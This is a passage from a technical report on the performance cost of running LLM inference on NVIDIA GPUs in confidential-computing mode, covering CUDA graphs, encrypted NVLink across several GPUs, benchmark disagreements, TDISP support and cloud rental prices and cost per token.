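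Both vLLM efforts recovered much less than the SGLang patches. One possible reason is that the short vLLM patch uses another thread only to copy tokens back from the GPU, and leaves the six small copies to the GPU on the main thread.

### CUDA graphs

CUDA graphs address a different source of overhead, the time added to each command that the CPU sends. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic model, using a graph reduced the ratio of protected to unprotected step time from 2.41 to 1.04.

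Real servers gain a lot from graphs too. With eight requests to Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM, protection cut throughput by a third with graphs and by 48% without them, from 246 to 127 tokens per second. Turning graphs off would make the protected server nine times slower. Graphs are normally on by default, but some research tools that inspect a model's internal activity need them off.

SGLang can also record graphs for prefill, which NVIDIA lists among its optimizations for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid's tests of Nemotron-3-Super-120B suggest that this helps about equally with and without confidential mode. With 16 requests, prefill graphs cut the mean time to first token from 1,114 to 380 milliseconds in confidential mode and from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds without it. The throughput loss from confidential mode stayed at 2 to 3%.

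### Commands or copies?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown of Qwen3.5-9B to the about 185 commands that vLLM still sends separately at each step, and advise operators to capture the full step in one graph. Yin and Wang tried full capture with Qwen3.6-27B and found it slightly worse than the default. They also report that running without graphs slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally, and conclude that sending commands separately doesn't explain the gap between the two servers.

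Both pairs of researchers used vLLM, so the choice of framework can't explain the disagreement. The version probably doesn't explain it either. Asad and Grunseid used 0.22, and Yin and Wang used the latest image available for a paper dated May 2026, so the two versions should be close.

The differences in model and load are a more promising explanation. The 9B model served eight requests and took 4.5 milliseconds per step without protection, while the 27B model served 128 and took more than 20 milliseconds. Sending 185 protected commands occupies the CPU for about 2.9 milliseconds. During a 20-millisecond step, the CPU can easily get ahead of the GPU, and the added launch time then doesn't lengthen the step. The synchronous runs on the B300 fit this explanation well. If each of 185 launches had added its full 12 microseconds, protection would have lengthened the step by 2.2 milliseconds,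 or more if the larger model needs more launches. The actual increase was 0.36 milliseconds, so full capture had almost no launch delay left to remove.

Launches may also have been faster on that machine. Yin and Wang ran their single-GPU tests with NVLink disabled in the driver, and Verma and Drean found that a B300's launch times jump when it enters multi-GPU mode. This might explain why graphs seemed much less important in Yin and Wang's paper than in the other two.

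For the small model, the evidence for the launch explanation is the close match between the predicted delay and the measured 2.3 milliseconds. But protection added almost the same delay, 2.2 milliseconds, to Qwen3-8B on SGLang with 16 requests, and Asad and Grunseid attribute that delay to the blocked copy. The copy worker appears to have removed nearly all of it without changing the number of launches. A similar blocked copy could easily have caused part of the delay on vLLM, where asynchronous scheduling was probably on. They can't rule this out with their synthetic model, because it has no asynchronous scheduler and so no overlap for a blocked copy to prevent.

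Neither paper tests a small model on vLLM at low load with graph capture and asynchronous scheduling switched separately, which would settle which cause dominates. On the present evidence, the blocked return of tokens is the main cause of overhead on a busy server that uses CUDA graphs. Launches are the main cause when graphs are off, and they may still matter when steps last only a few milliseconds. An operator with a busy server should therefore look for a copy worker first, then test whether full capture helps.

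### Which fixes are in released software

| Software | Change | Released? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Flag to turn off asynchronous scheduling | Yes | No |
| vLLM | Worker thread for returning tokens | Known only as a research patch | No |
| SGLang | Copy worker | Not in 0.5.12 or 0.5.13; unclear for later versions | Unclear |
| FlashInfer | Autotuner that uses the GPU's clock | Yes, according to its documentation | Yes, in confidential mode |
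| TensorRT-LLM | Copy worker and less pinned memory | Apparently, in release candidates of 1.3.0 | Apparently |

FlashInfer's fix requires no action by the operator. According to the library's benchmarking guide, the autotuner switches to the GPU's clock when it detects confidential mode. Users can override this choice with the setting FlashInfer provides for each timer.

vLLM has moved in the opposite direction. The release notes for version 0.11.1 announced that vLLM expected to enable asynchronous scheduling by default in the next release, which suits ordinary GPUs. An operator in confidential mode has to know about the flag and set it by hand. Yin and Wang argue that serving programs should detect the mode and change their defaults themselves. Their H200 and 512-request results suggest that a copy worker would be a better default than simply turning asynchronous scheduling off.

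SGLang's status is harder to establish. NVIDIA had to add one unreleased change to SGLang 0.5.12 and another to FlashInfer for its own benchmark. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the copy worker was not yet standard in the serving programs they tested, and that developers working on the same problem had reported penalties of 40 to 87% at high load without it. vLLM and SGLang have both released newer versions since then. By August, NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.4.0* (2026), a platform for running these programs across many servers, included vLLM 0.26.0 and SGLang 0.5.16, and SGLang's *environment variables* page already refers to version 1.0. These newer versions may not include the copy worker, so an operator has to check the build or run a paired test.

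LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, recently turned on by default a scheduler that extends overlap to speculative decoding, which already loses more performance than most techniques in confidential mode. The same work removed a point where the CPU had to wait for data from the GPU, which should also help protected servers.

TensorRT-LLM seems to be the furthest along in adopting these fixes, since Verma and Drean measured low overhead with a numbered release candidate, while their patched SGLang was a development build. They expect later NVIDIA drivers to include some of the fixes, so that serving programs won't need their own.

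## Measurements across several GPUs and servers

With patched software, a protected server on one GPU can run within a few percent of its normal speed, but many of the largest open models don't fit on one GPU. The 397 billion weights of Qwen3.5-397B take up about 400 GB at 8 bits each, while a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory. An operator has to spread the model over at least three B200s, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink at every layer. Hopper GPUs leave this traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt it and lose some speed.

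### What the GPUs send to each other

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs. Every GPU multiplies the same input by its own share of the weights to get a partial result. Before they can start the next layer, the GPUs perform an all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives each GPU the total. If a model represents each token as 4,096 two-byte numbers, an all-reduce covers 8 KB per token. That comes to 256 KB for a decode step with 32 requests, but about 270 MB for 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens each. The all-reduce time in prefill therefore depends mainly on NVLink's bandwidth, while in decode it depends mainly on how quickly a small message arrives.

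Expert parallelism places different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the GPUs send every token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results, a pattern known as all-to-all. Operators can combine this with data parallelism for attention, where each GPU holds a full copy of the attention weights and handles only its own requests, so attention needs no all-reduce.

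Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so data crosses NVLink only between blocks. Asad and Grunseid write that pipeline parallelism has essentially no overhead in confidential mode, but they don't report testing this.

### Hopper: one GPU or the whole server

On Hopper, a confidential VM can have either one GPU or all eight. The eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, works only on air-cooled servers with four NVLink switches, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The server encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA says this is for performance, and that attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

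Since one customer has the whole server, no other customer shares its NVLink connections, but someone with physical access could still try to tap them. The mode is also wasteful for medium-sized models, because a customer who needs two GPUs has to take eight. Customers who want encryption between H100s have to send the data through the CPU, as *Confidential LLM Inference* points out, which is much slower.

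Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated how much encryption between GPUs would slow training without dedicated hardware. NVIDIA had not released a driver for it, so they wrote their own encryption kernels and added them to ordinary multi-GPU training. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

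Lee and colleagues' encryption kernels ran on the same GPU cores as the training. Each all-reduce among n GPUs needed 4 × (n − 1) encryption or decryption operations. GPT-2 XL used 142 all-reduces per step, which meant 1,704 operations per step on four GPUs. Combining the all-reduces into fewer, larger exchanges cut the slowdown to about threefold. Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against a real H100, but with only one GPU, which left out traffic between GPUs. Their results help explain why NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper, but they don't apply to Blackwell, which has encryption hardware on the link.

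### Blackwell: encrypted NVLink and fixed partitions

A respondent in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* promised encryption at "(near) line speeds". The software came later than the hardware. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but its release notes from that month listed only single-GPU support for the B200. A user in the thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink on driver 590.

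Yin and Wang tested how an operator can divide a B300 server among customers. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the NVLink switches before a confidential VM starts. It offered 15 partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. When Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs side by side, each with two GPUs, neither VM could see the other's GPUs. Because the partition sizes are fixed, a model that needs three GPUs must run in a partition of four.

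The hardware allows operators to divide a server among customers, but NVIDIA's reference design for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, does not. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires operators to assign all the GPUs on a host to one confidential VM.

Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in one partition, about 45 times the speed of a protected copy from the CPU within one context. NVLink therefore remains fast in confidential mode, but they didn't repeat the test with the mode off, so the result doesn't show how much encryption slows it. With NVLink disabled, traffic between the GPUs fell back to a network protocol and reached about 10 MB/s.

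### What encryption does to bandwidth

Asad and Grunseid compared both modes on four B200s. The table gives their raw figures, with the changes recalculated from them.

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read by GPU cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write by GPU cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
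| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The figures in the first four rows are far too high for a single pair of GPUs. They are probably totals over all twelve directions among the four GPUs, which would mean about 760 GB/s per direction with the mode off.

Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for all-reduce and all-to-all, which doesn't match their own bandwidth figures. They say the loss is this low because these operations overlap many transfers, which hides part of the overhead. But recalculating from their bandwidths gives a 16% loss for all-reduce, close to the 18% for plain transfers by GPU cores, so overlap seems to hide little of the overhead.

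When bandwidth is 16% lower, an exchange takes 19% longer. If exchanges take up a fifth of a step and don't overlap with computation, the whole step takes about 4% longer. The lower bandwidth would slow a server by at most 19%, even if the server only exchanged data. Training is closer to this limit than inference because it exchanges more data. When Asad and Grunseid trained a 41B dense model on eight B200s, protection lengthened each step by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. With an 8-bit number format, which shortens the computation but not the exchanges, the increase was 24%.

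The result for small writes would be more worrying for decode, and Asad and Grunseid write that this delay hurts expert parallelism. But the two times are close to those they measured for submitting a single kernel (3.45 and 15.7 microseconds), so they may have timed the CPU's command rather than the link. Their serving results also suggest that the delay doesn't occur in every exchange. With one request on eight GPUs, a decode step took 5.8 milliseconds without protection, and they measured no slowdown with protection, although an extra 11 microseconds for each exchange in dozens of layers would have lengthened the step noticeably.

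Confidential mode also blocks multicast, which lets an NVLink switch copy one message to several GPUs. SGLang can use multicast in a kernel that combines an all-reduce with the normalization step that follows. The patched version keeps this kernel but avoids multicast, so Asad and Grunseid's serving results include any resulting slowdown.

### Serving a large model on four and eight GPUs

Their main serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token. They ran it on patched SGLang with tensor parallelism and kept 32 requests in progress, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. On eight B200s, they ran two sessions with five runs in each mode. The median throughput loss was 3.6% in one session (from 2,586 to 2,493 tokens per second) and 2.8% in the other (from 2,582 to 2,510). In one session on four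 B200s, the loss was 1.5% (from 2,458 to 2,420).

Asad and Grunseid attribute the smaller loss on four GPUs to the smaller amount of encrypted traffic. Each GPU also does twice as much computation between exchanges, so exchanges take up less of the step.

The number of GPUs per copy of the model affected total output much more than encryption did. Four GPUs produced almost as many tokens as eight, because this model does too little computation per token to keep eight busy. With 64 requests, the protected eight-GPU server produced 3,943 tokens per second, compared with 4,170 without protection. Two four-GPU copies with 32 requests each would produce about 4,840 if they didn't slow each other down. Each copy needs its own set of weights, which leaves less memory for KV caches.

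On eight GPUs, the loss depended strongly on answer length. The last column of the next table shows how much time protection added to a round of 32 answers. The time for a round is 32 times the answer length, divided by throughput.

| Answer length, tokens | Mode off, tokens/s | Mode on, tokens/s | Loss | Added per round, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.8 |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.8 |
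| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 1.0 |
| 2,048, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| 2,048, median of five runs | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.9 |
| 2,048, median of five more | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% | 0.7 |

Asad and Grunseid describe the loss as falling from 14.4% to about 1%, but the lower figure comes from a single run, which gave 1.1%. Their repeated runs with the same settings gave about 3%, so a fall from 14% to 3% is a better summary. Another single run with those settings, from their test of different loads, gave 4.8%.

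Apart from the 1.1% run, protection added 0.7 to 1.0 seconds to each round, whether the answers had 256 tokens or 2,048. Almost all of the overhead therefore arises once per request rather than with each token. Serving more requests at once didn't reduce the loss, which was within the noise at 1 and 8 requests, 3.4% at 16, and 5.4% at both 64 and 128. This is because more requests bring more prompts, so the total overhead grows along with the rest of the work.

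Asad and Grunseid conclude that the delay comes from encrypting the all-reduces during prefill. The timing of the delay fits this explanation, but the delay is too long. If encryption makes exchanges 19% longer, a delay of 0.8 seconds requires more than 4 seconds of exchanges. Without protection, a whole round with 256-token answers took only 4.8 seconds, and about half of that was decode, which leaves at most about 2.4 seconds for prefill.

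In another series with 32 requests, protection added about 0.6 seconds per round with 512-token prompts and 512-token answers, and about the same with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. The longer prompts should have caused more delay, because they create more encrypted traffic.

Asad and Grunseid support their explanation by pointing out that GPU utilization was higher in confidential mode where throughput was lower. They take this to mean that the GPU was busy encrypting, but a GPU also counts as busy while a communication kernel waits for another GPU.

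The delay works out to about 25 milliseconds per request. A fixed delay could come from software, for example from slow kernel launches when the server starts on a new prompt. At about 31 microseconds per launch in an eight-GPU group, a few hundred launches would account for a good part of the delay. Asad and Grunseid didn't profile this stage, so the cause is unknown. If it is slow launching, better software could reduce the loss, which they describe as a hardware floor.

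### Parallelism and prompt length

Asad and Grunseid also varied prompt length under two layouts. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs, with attention split across pairs of GPUs. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight, with expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism for attention. Both tests used 32 requests and 256-token answers.

| Prompt length, tokens | Attention split: loss | Added per round, s | Attention not split: loss | Added per round, s |
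|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 0.7 | 11.1% | 1.2 |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 1.3 | 8.3% | 1.1 |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 1.5 | 2.2% | 0.5 |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 3.1 | 1.9% | 0.8 |

When attention was split across GPUs, the added time roughly quadrupled as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Without the split, the added time showed no clear trend, so the percentage overhead fell as prompts took longer to process. This fits Asad and Grunseid's explanation that long prompts create more encrypted all-reduce traffic. They recommend expert and data parallelism over tensor parallelism for long contexts.

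The comparison does not isolate the effect of the layout because the model, the number format and the number of GPUs also changed. These runs also had overlap scheduling and CUDA graphs for prefill turned off. In a test of MiniMax-M2.7 with those features on and tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs, 32,000-token prompts showed no loss (1,155 tokens per second without protection and 1,159 with it). That test's 16 requests and 2,048-token answers would dilute the delay, but wider tensor parallelism should have made it larger. Running one model in both layouts would isolate the effect of the layout. Until someone does, an operator with long prompts should test both.

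### NVIDIA's B300 results

In the subtitle of its 2026 benchmark of Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, NVIDIA promises security at "98% of performance". NVIDIA ran the model with SGLang, which it had patched for confidential mode, and used 1,024-token answers. The table gives the throughput losses.

| Requests in progress | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
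| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen results reach 98% of normal throughput. The average loss is 3.9%, so "96%" would describe the table better. The body of the post uses the more cautious wording "up to 98%".

NVIDIA reports throughput per GPU but doesn't say how many GPUs it used. The weights are too large for one B300, so the model must have run on at least two. The virtual machine had 256 virtual CPUs, which would suit a test that used the whole server. NVIDIA also doesn't say how it divided the model among the GPUs, so readers can't tell how much encrypted traffic the test produced.

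The post lists time to first token among its metrics and introduces its table as including this measure, but the table has no column for it. Asad and Grunseid give only throughput for their multi-GPU serving tests. This gap is important because their results suggest that most of the delay arises at the start of a request, when the user is waiting for the first token.

The losses NVIDIA measured are also smaller with longer prompts at most loads, which is consistent with a fixed delay per request. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 8.3% for the same model with 8,000-token prompts and 32 requests, compared with NVIDIA's 1.0%. The model's answers in their test were only a quarter as long, so a fixed delay would take up a larger share of the time. They had also turned off two features that NVIDIA may have left on.

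NVIDIA ran its baseline without an SGLang option for symmetric memory, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. An operator who already uses this option on unprotected servers could lose more performance than the table shows.

### Traffic between servers

Because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, a network card can't access GPU memory directly. Data instead goes through a bounce buffer and the CPU to the network, then through another CPU and bounce buffer to the receiving GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference*, citing earlier work, puts the limit of this route at 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s for direct transfers. The data must also be encrypted on the network, and IPsec, a standard way to do this, can add up to 90% overhead, according to the paper. The 3 GB/s limit matches the speed of the slowest copies on the H100. Newer machines copy at about 10 GB/s per context, so they may also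 transfer data between servers faster.

Few operators need several servers just to fit a model. Eight B300s have over 2 TB of memory, enough for a model with more than a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. But large services also use several servers for speed. Some run prefill and decode on separate machines so that long prompts don't interrupt answers in progress, which requires sending each prompt's KV cache across the network. At 327,680 bytes per token, as in Llama 2 70B, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt is 2.6 GB. Moving it would take about 0.07 seconds at 40 GB/s, 0.3 seconds at 10 GB/s and 0.9 seconds at 3 GB/s.

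This delay would come before most of the answer, so a chat user might notice it with long prompts. Asad and Grunseid say the arrangement is harder to build in confidential mode, but they did not measure it. An operator could avoid the network by running the two phases on different GPUs in one confidential VM. The cache would then cross NVLink, which loses only 11 to 18% of its bandwidth.

### Who checks the NVLink switches?

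On a B300 server, a customer can verify the confidential VM, each GPU's report, and the state of the NVLink connections as seen from inside the VM. Yin and Wang point out that the customer can't verify Fabric Manager, its configuration, or the routing tables it loads into the switches. The host controls all three, and they determine where NVLink traffic can go.

Encryption limits what a dishonest operator could learn by misrouting traffic, as long as only the customer's own GPUs hold the keys. The operator could still interrupt the traffic, but confidential computing doesn't protect against that. Even so, the customer has to trust a part of the machine that attestation doesn't cover. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, by contrast, attestation covers the switches but NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

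Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a VM that customers can attest, and signing the routing tables. Most of this work would happen when the operator sets up a partition, so it would probably lengthen start-up rather than slow down each request.

### TDISP and direct access to private memory

TDISP would remove the bounce buffers between CPU and GPU. According to Asad and Grunseid, it could also make GPUDirect RDMA possible in confidential mode if the network card supported TDISP too. It would not change NVLink encryption.

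Hardware support for TDISP is ahead of software support. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP as an option for Blackwell with compatible CPUs, firmware and drivers. Intel states that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, its version of the technology, and it expected software support in late 2025 or later. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O).

Linux support is arriving in stages. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* added link encryption for AMD, but only a skeleton for TDISP. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four planned phases:

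1. encrypt the PCIe link
2. lock the device's configuration and let the VM accept it
3. allow the device to access private memory
4. add certificates and measurements for attestation

Kardashevskiy's patches, posted in February 2026, covered the second phase. Link encryption alone doesn't remove the bounce buffers, so the performance gain requires the third phase. In March, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption for Intel's TDX Connect. Xu aimed for Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive".

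In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, also describes TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available". An operator who buys machines now should therefore plan for bounce buffers and can't assume that a later software update will remove them on every server.

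### Confidential mode across a whole rack

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends confidential mode beyond a single server. NVIDIA says the protection covers the whole NVL72 rack, which connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview and VentureBeat report that the rack encrypts traffic on every bus, including NVLink. NVIDIA says the rack is "now in full production".

Connecting 72 GPUs in one rack with encrypted NVLink could remove much of the need to send data over the slower network. A service could run prefill on some of the GPUs and decode on others, and the KV caches would move between them over NVLink. The rack also uses NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs, so customers would no longer have to trust Intel or AMD in addition to NVIDIA.

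NVIDIA's product pages give no overhead figure for confidential mode on the rack, and the Blackwell results are a poor basis for predicting it because the rack has a different CPU, GPU and link between them. The number of GPUs in the group may also matter, since kernel launches on the B200 were already slower in an eight-GPU group.

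## Cloud catalogues and price lists

Operators without their own servers must rent confidential GPUs from cloud providers, which offer much less than the hardware supports. The providers' catalogues list machine types, locations and prices, but not how many machines are free, what large customers pay after negotiating, or how many customers use confidential mode.

Customers can't always rent a machine that a cloud provider lists. In *Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a user reports being unable to create a confidential H100 machine despite choosing a supported machine type and having enough quota (permission to rent a certain number of GPUs). Google's system rejected the request because the project lacked access to the feature. The user calls it a preview feature, so this probably happened before the general release in July 2025.

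### Which confidential GPUs are for rent

According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, only Azure and Google Cloud had confidential H100s in production in September 2025, and no cloud offered a confidential B100. A year later, the two providers listed three types of machine between them:

| Machine | GPU | Locations | General release | Listing as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | One H100, 94 GB | 4 regions | September 2024 | June 2026 (region count undated) |
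| Google A3 High | One H100, 80 GB | 3 zones in 3 regions | July 2025 | September 2026 |
| Google G4 | One RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | 36 zones in 19 regions | August 2026 | September 2026 |

Azure's confidential GPU offering has changed little since 2024. Hande (2024), in *General Availability*, announced the machines in East US 2 and West Europe and recommended them for small to medium-sized models. Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* still lists a single size, with one GPU. The price tracker CloudPrice lists that size in four regions (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*), compared with 28 for the non-confidential version (*Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*).

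Google has expanded faster. Google Cloud's *Release notes* date the preview of the confidential G4 to June 16, 2026, and its general release to August 7. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Google offers it in every region that has ordinary G4 machines. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* still listed the confidential H100 in only three zones, in the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio.

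The G4 offers weaker protection than the A3 High, the H100 machine. The A3 High uses Intel TDX, while the G4 uses AMD SEV. SEV encrypts the VM's memory but lacks the protection that the newer SEV-SNP adds against a host that tampers with that memory. A customer who chooses the G4 for its price or location therefore has to trust the cloud provider more.

Each of the three machines has one GPU, even though the hardware supports confidential VMs with eight. Google Cloud doesn't let customers join its confidential GPU machines into clusters. Each machine can hold the weights of GPT-OSS-120B but not those of Qwen3.5-397B.

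The GPUs in confidential machines are also a generation or more behind those in ordinary ones. Google's May 2026 price list for ordinary machines, *加速器优化型定价*, includes servers with eight H200s or eight B200s, but neither GPU was on its confidential list four months later. Buck (2026) announced on December 1, in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, that AWS customers could rent Vera Rubin machines, which are two generations newer than the H100.

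A cloud provider may offer a chip that supports confidential mode without letting customers use that mode. Microsoft, for example, has previewed machines with one or two RTX PRO 6000s and Intel's Granite Rapids processors. The GPU supports confidential mode and the processor supports TDX, but Microsoft would still have to offer the two as a confidential VM.

These standard lists also omit some supply. Lugani and Narjala report that Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on confidential Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud, in a setup the two companies engineered together. Specialist hosts such as Phala sell confidential GPUs too.

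On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run protected models on dedicated physical servers in other companies' data centers, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026). A customer with a whole server would no longer face the one-GPU limit, but the announcement doesn't establish what providers will charge or when they will have servers available.

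### What protection adds to the hourly price

Google charges separately for confidential mode. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, as of June 2026, sets a fee for each virtual CPU, each GiB of memory and each H100. The A3 High machine has 26 virtual CPUs, 234 GB of memory and one GPU. With flex-start, a way of buying GPUs for limited periods when capacity is available, the hourly fee is:

- CPUs: 26 × $0.00119 = $0.031
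- memory: 234 × $0.000104 = $0.024
- GPU: $0.457
- total: $0.51

Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists the ordinary machine at $4.79 an hour, so confidential computing raises the price by 10.7%, to about $5.30. Almost 90% of the surcharge is for the GPU. Google scheduled new flex-start prices for November 2026, so the percentage may have changed since.

The surcharge is similar for the other ways of buying the machine. In the next table, the ordinary on-demand and spot prices are one eighth of the price of Google's eight-GPU server. Spot machines are cheaper because Google can take them back at any time.

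| How the customer buys | Ordinary, per hour | Surcharge, per hour | Increase | Available with protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $11.06 | $1.10 | 9.9% | No |
| Flex-start | $4.79 | $0.51 | 10.7% | Yes |
| Spot | $4.51 | $0.44 | 9.7% | Yes |

The last column matters more to a continuous service than the surcharge. Google lists an on-demand fee for the confidential H100, but according to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, the machine is available only through spot and flex-start. A flex-start machine can run for at most seven days, after which the operator has to start another one, pass attestation again and reload the model. The operator can't secure the replacement in advance because Google doesn't accept reservations for it.

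These restrictions don't apply to the G4, which customers can buy on demand or reserve. During the preview, Google waived its own surcharge and a license fee to NVIDIA, but it planned to charge them after the general release. The June price list doesn't yet include the G4's surcharge. In May, the machine without protection cost $4.50 an hour on demand and $2.25 with flex-start.

Azure probably charges nothing extra for the confidential machine. CloudPrice lists the same lowest price, $5,095.40 a month ($6.98 an hour), for it and its ordinary counterpart. Another price tracker, Cloud Mercato, lists the confidential machine at $6.98 an hour in East US 2, and the ordinary machine can't be cheaper there if $6.98 is its lowest price anywhere. This evidence is weaker than Google's own list because both trackers are undated and prices may have changed between their updates.

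Location makes a larger difference on Azure. The confidential machine costs $7.89 an hour in Central US, $9.73 in South Central US and $10.74 in West Europe, which is 54% more than in East US 2. West Europe is the only European region that offers it. Cloud Mercato's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure* lists the ordinary machine at $8.38 in North Europe. A customer who could use either region would therefore pay 28% more per hour for the confidential machine, even if Azure charges no fee for the protection itself.

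Hourly list prices also overstate what long-term customers pay. Cloud Mercato's yearly prices for the confidential machine, presumably for customers who commit to a full year, are 25 to 39% lower than a year at the hourly rate. Google Cloud states that choosing a confidential VM doesn't affect a customer's contractual discounts on the underlying machine, but doesn't say whether those discounts also apply to the surcharge.

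### From hourly price to cost per token

A customer who rents a confidential GPU pays the surcharge and also gets fewer tokens per hour. Idle time raises the cost further, because the customer pays for the machine whether or not it has requests to answer:

cost per token = hourly price / (tokens per hour at full load × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the machine's capacity that the operator uses. Dividing the protected cost by the ordinary cost gives:

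relative cost per token = (1 + surcharge) / (1 − throughput loss) × (ordinary utilization / confidential utilization)

With no surcharge and equal utilization, a 3% throughput loss gives a relative cost of 1 / 0.97, or 1.03. A 39% loss, the largest that Asad and Grunseid measured with unpatched SGLang on one GPU, gives 1 / 0.61, or 1.64.

In the 39% case, protection would raise the cost of running Qwen3-8B from about 20 cents to about 33 cents per million output tokens. These estimates use throughput of 11,137 tokens per second without protection and 6,805 with it, and Google's flex-start price of $64.44 an hour for eight B200s, or about $8.06 per GPU. They assume a fully loaded GPU and no surcharge, and Google doesn't list a confidential B200.

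The best estimates for machines that customers can rent combine a price and a benchmark from the same cloud. Wang and colleagues measured throughput losses of 15.0% and 17.5% on Google's H100, which make protected tokens 30% and 34% more expensive when combined with the 10.7% surcharge. The ETH team measured losses of 4.4 to 7.5% on Azure, which make protected tokens about 5 to 8% more expensive if there is no surcharge. The two teams used different models, software and loads, so price alone doesn't explain the gap between the clouds.

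Utilization can matter more than either the surcharge or the throughput loss. A small fleet usually has to keep a larger share of its machines spare, because its demand varies more in proportion to its size. Suppose each machine's worth of demand comes and goes independently, and the operator keeps enough machines for average demand plus two standard deviations. The standard deviation is then roughly the square root of the average:

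- ordinary fleet: average demand for 64 machines, so 64 + 2 × 8 = 80 machines, with 80% in use
- confidential fleet: average demand for 4 machines, so 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 machines, with 50% in use

Real demand is less tidy, since many users work during the same hours, but a new confidential service could easily face a gap of this size. The ratio of 80% to 50% multiplies the cost per token by 1.6:

| Surcharge | Utilization, ordinary and confidential | 3% loss | 15% loss | 39% loss |
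|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.64 |
| 10.7% | Equal | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.81 |
| 10.7% | 80% and 50% | 1.83 | 2.08 | 2.90 |

With well-tuned software, the half-used fleet raises the cost far more than protection does. An operator can reduce this extra cost by sending ordinary requests to protected machines with spare capacity, as long as ordinary and confidential users share the same model. Ordinary users don't need to check the attestation report. Renting by the hour can also help, because the operator can return idle machines, but cold starts are slow, and an operator who gives up a confidential H100 on Google may have to wait for another.

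The formula compares machines with the same GPU. When the newest GPUs aren't available in confidential mode, the customer has to compare the tokens per dollar of two different GPUs. The older GPU could be cheaper per token for a model that fits on either. Google's flex-start price was 52% higher for eight B200s than for eight H200s, but in Yin and Wang's unprotected tests of Qwen3.6-27B, even the B300, which is newer than the B200, was only 29% faster than the H200.

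### Why token prices are hard to compare

Many customers buy tokens instead of renting GPUs. The difference between what attested and ordinary hosts charge for the same open model can depend more on the hosts' profit margins and how they run the model than on confidential mode, so comparing token prices may not be a more direct test than comparing GPU rental prices.

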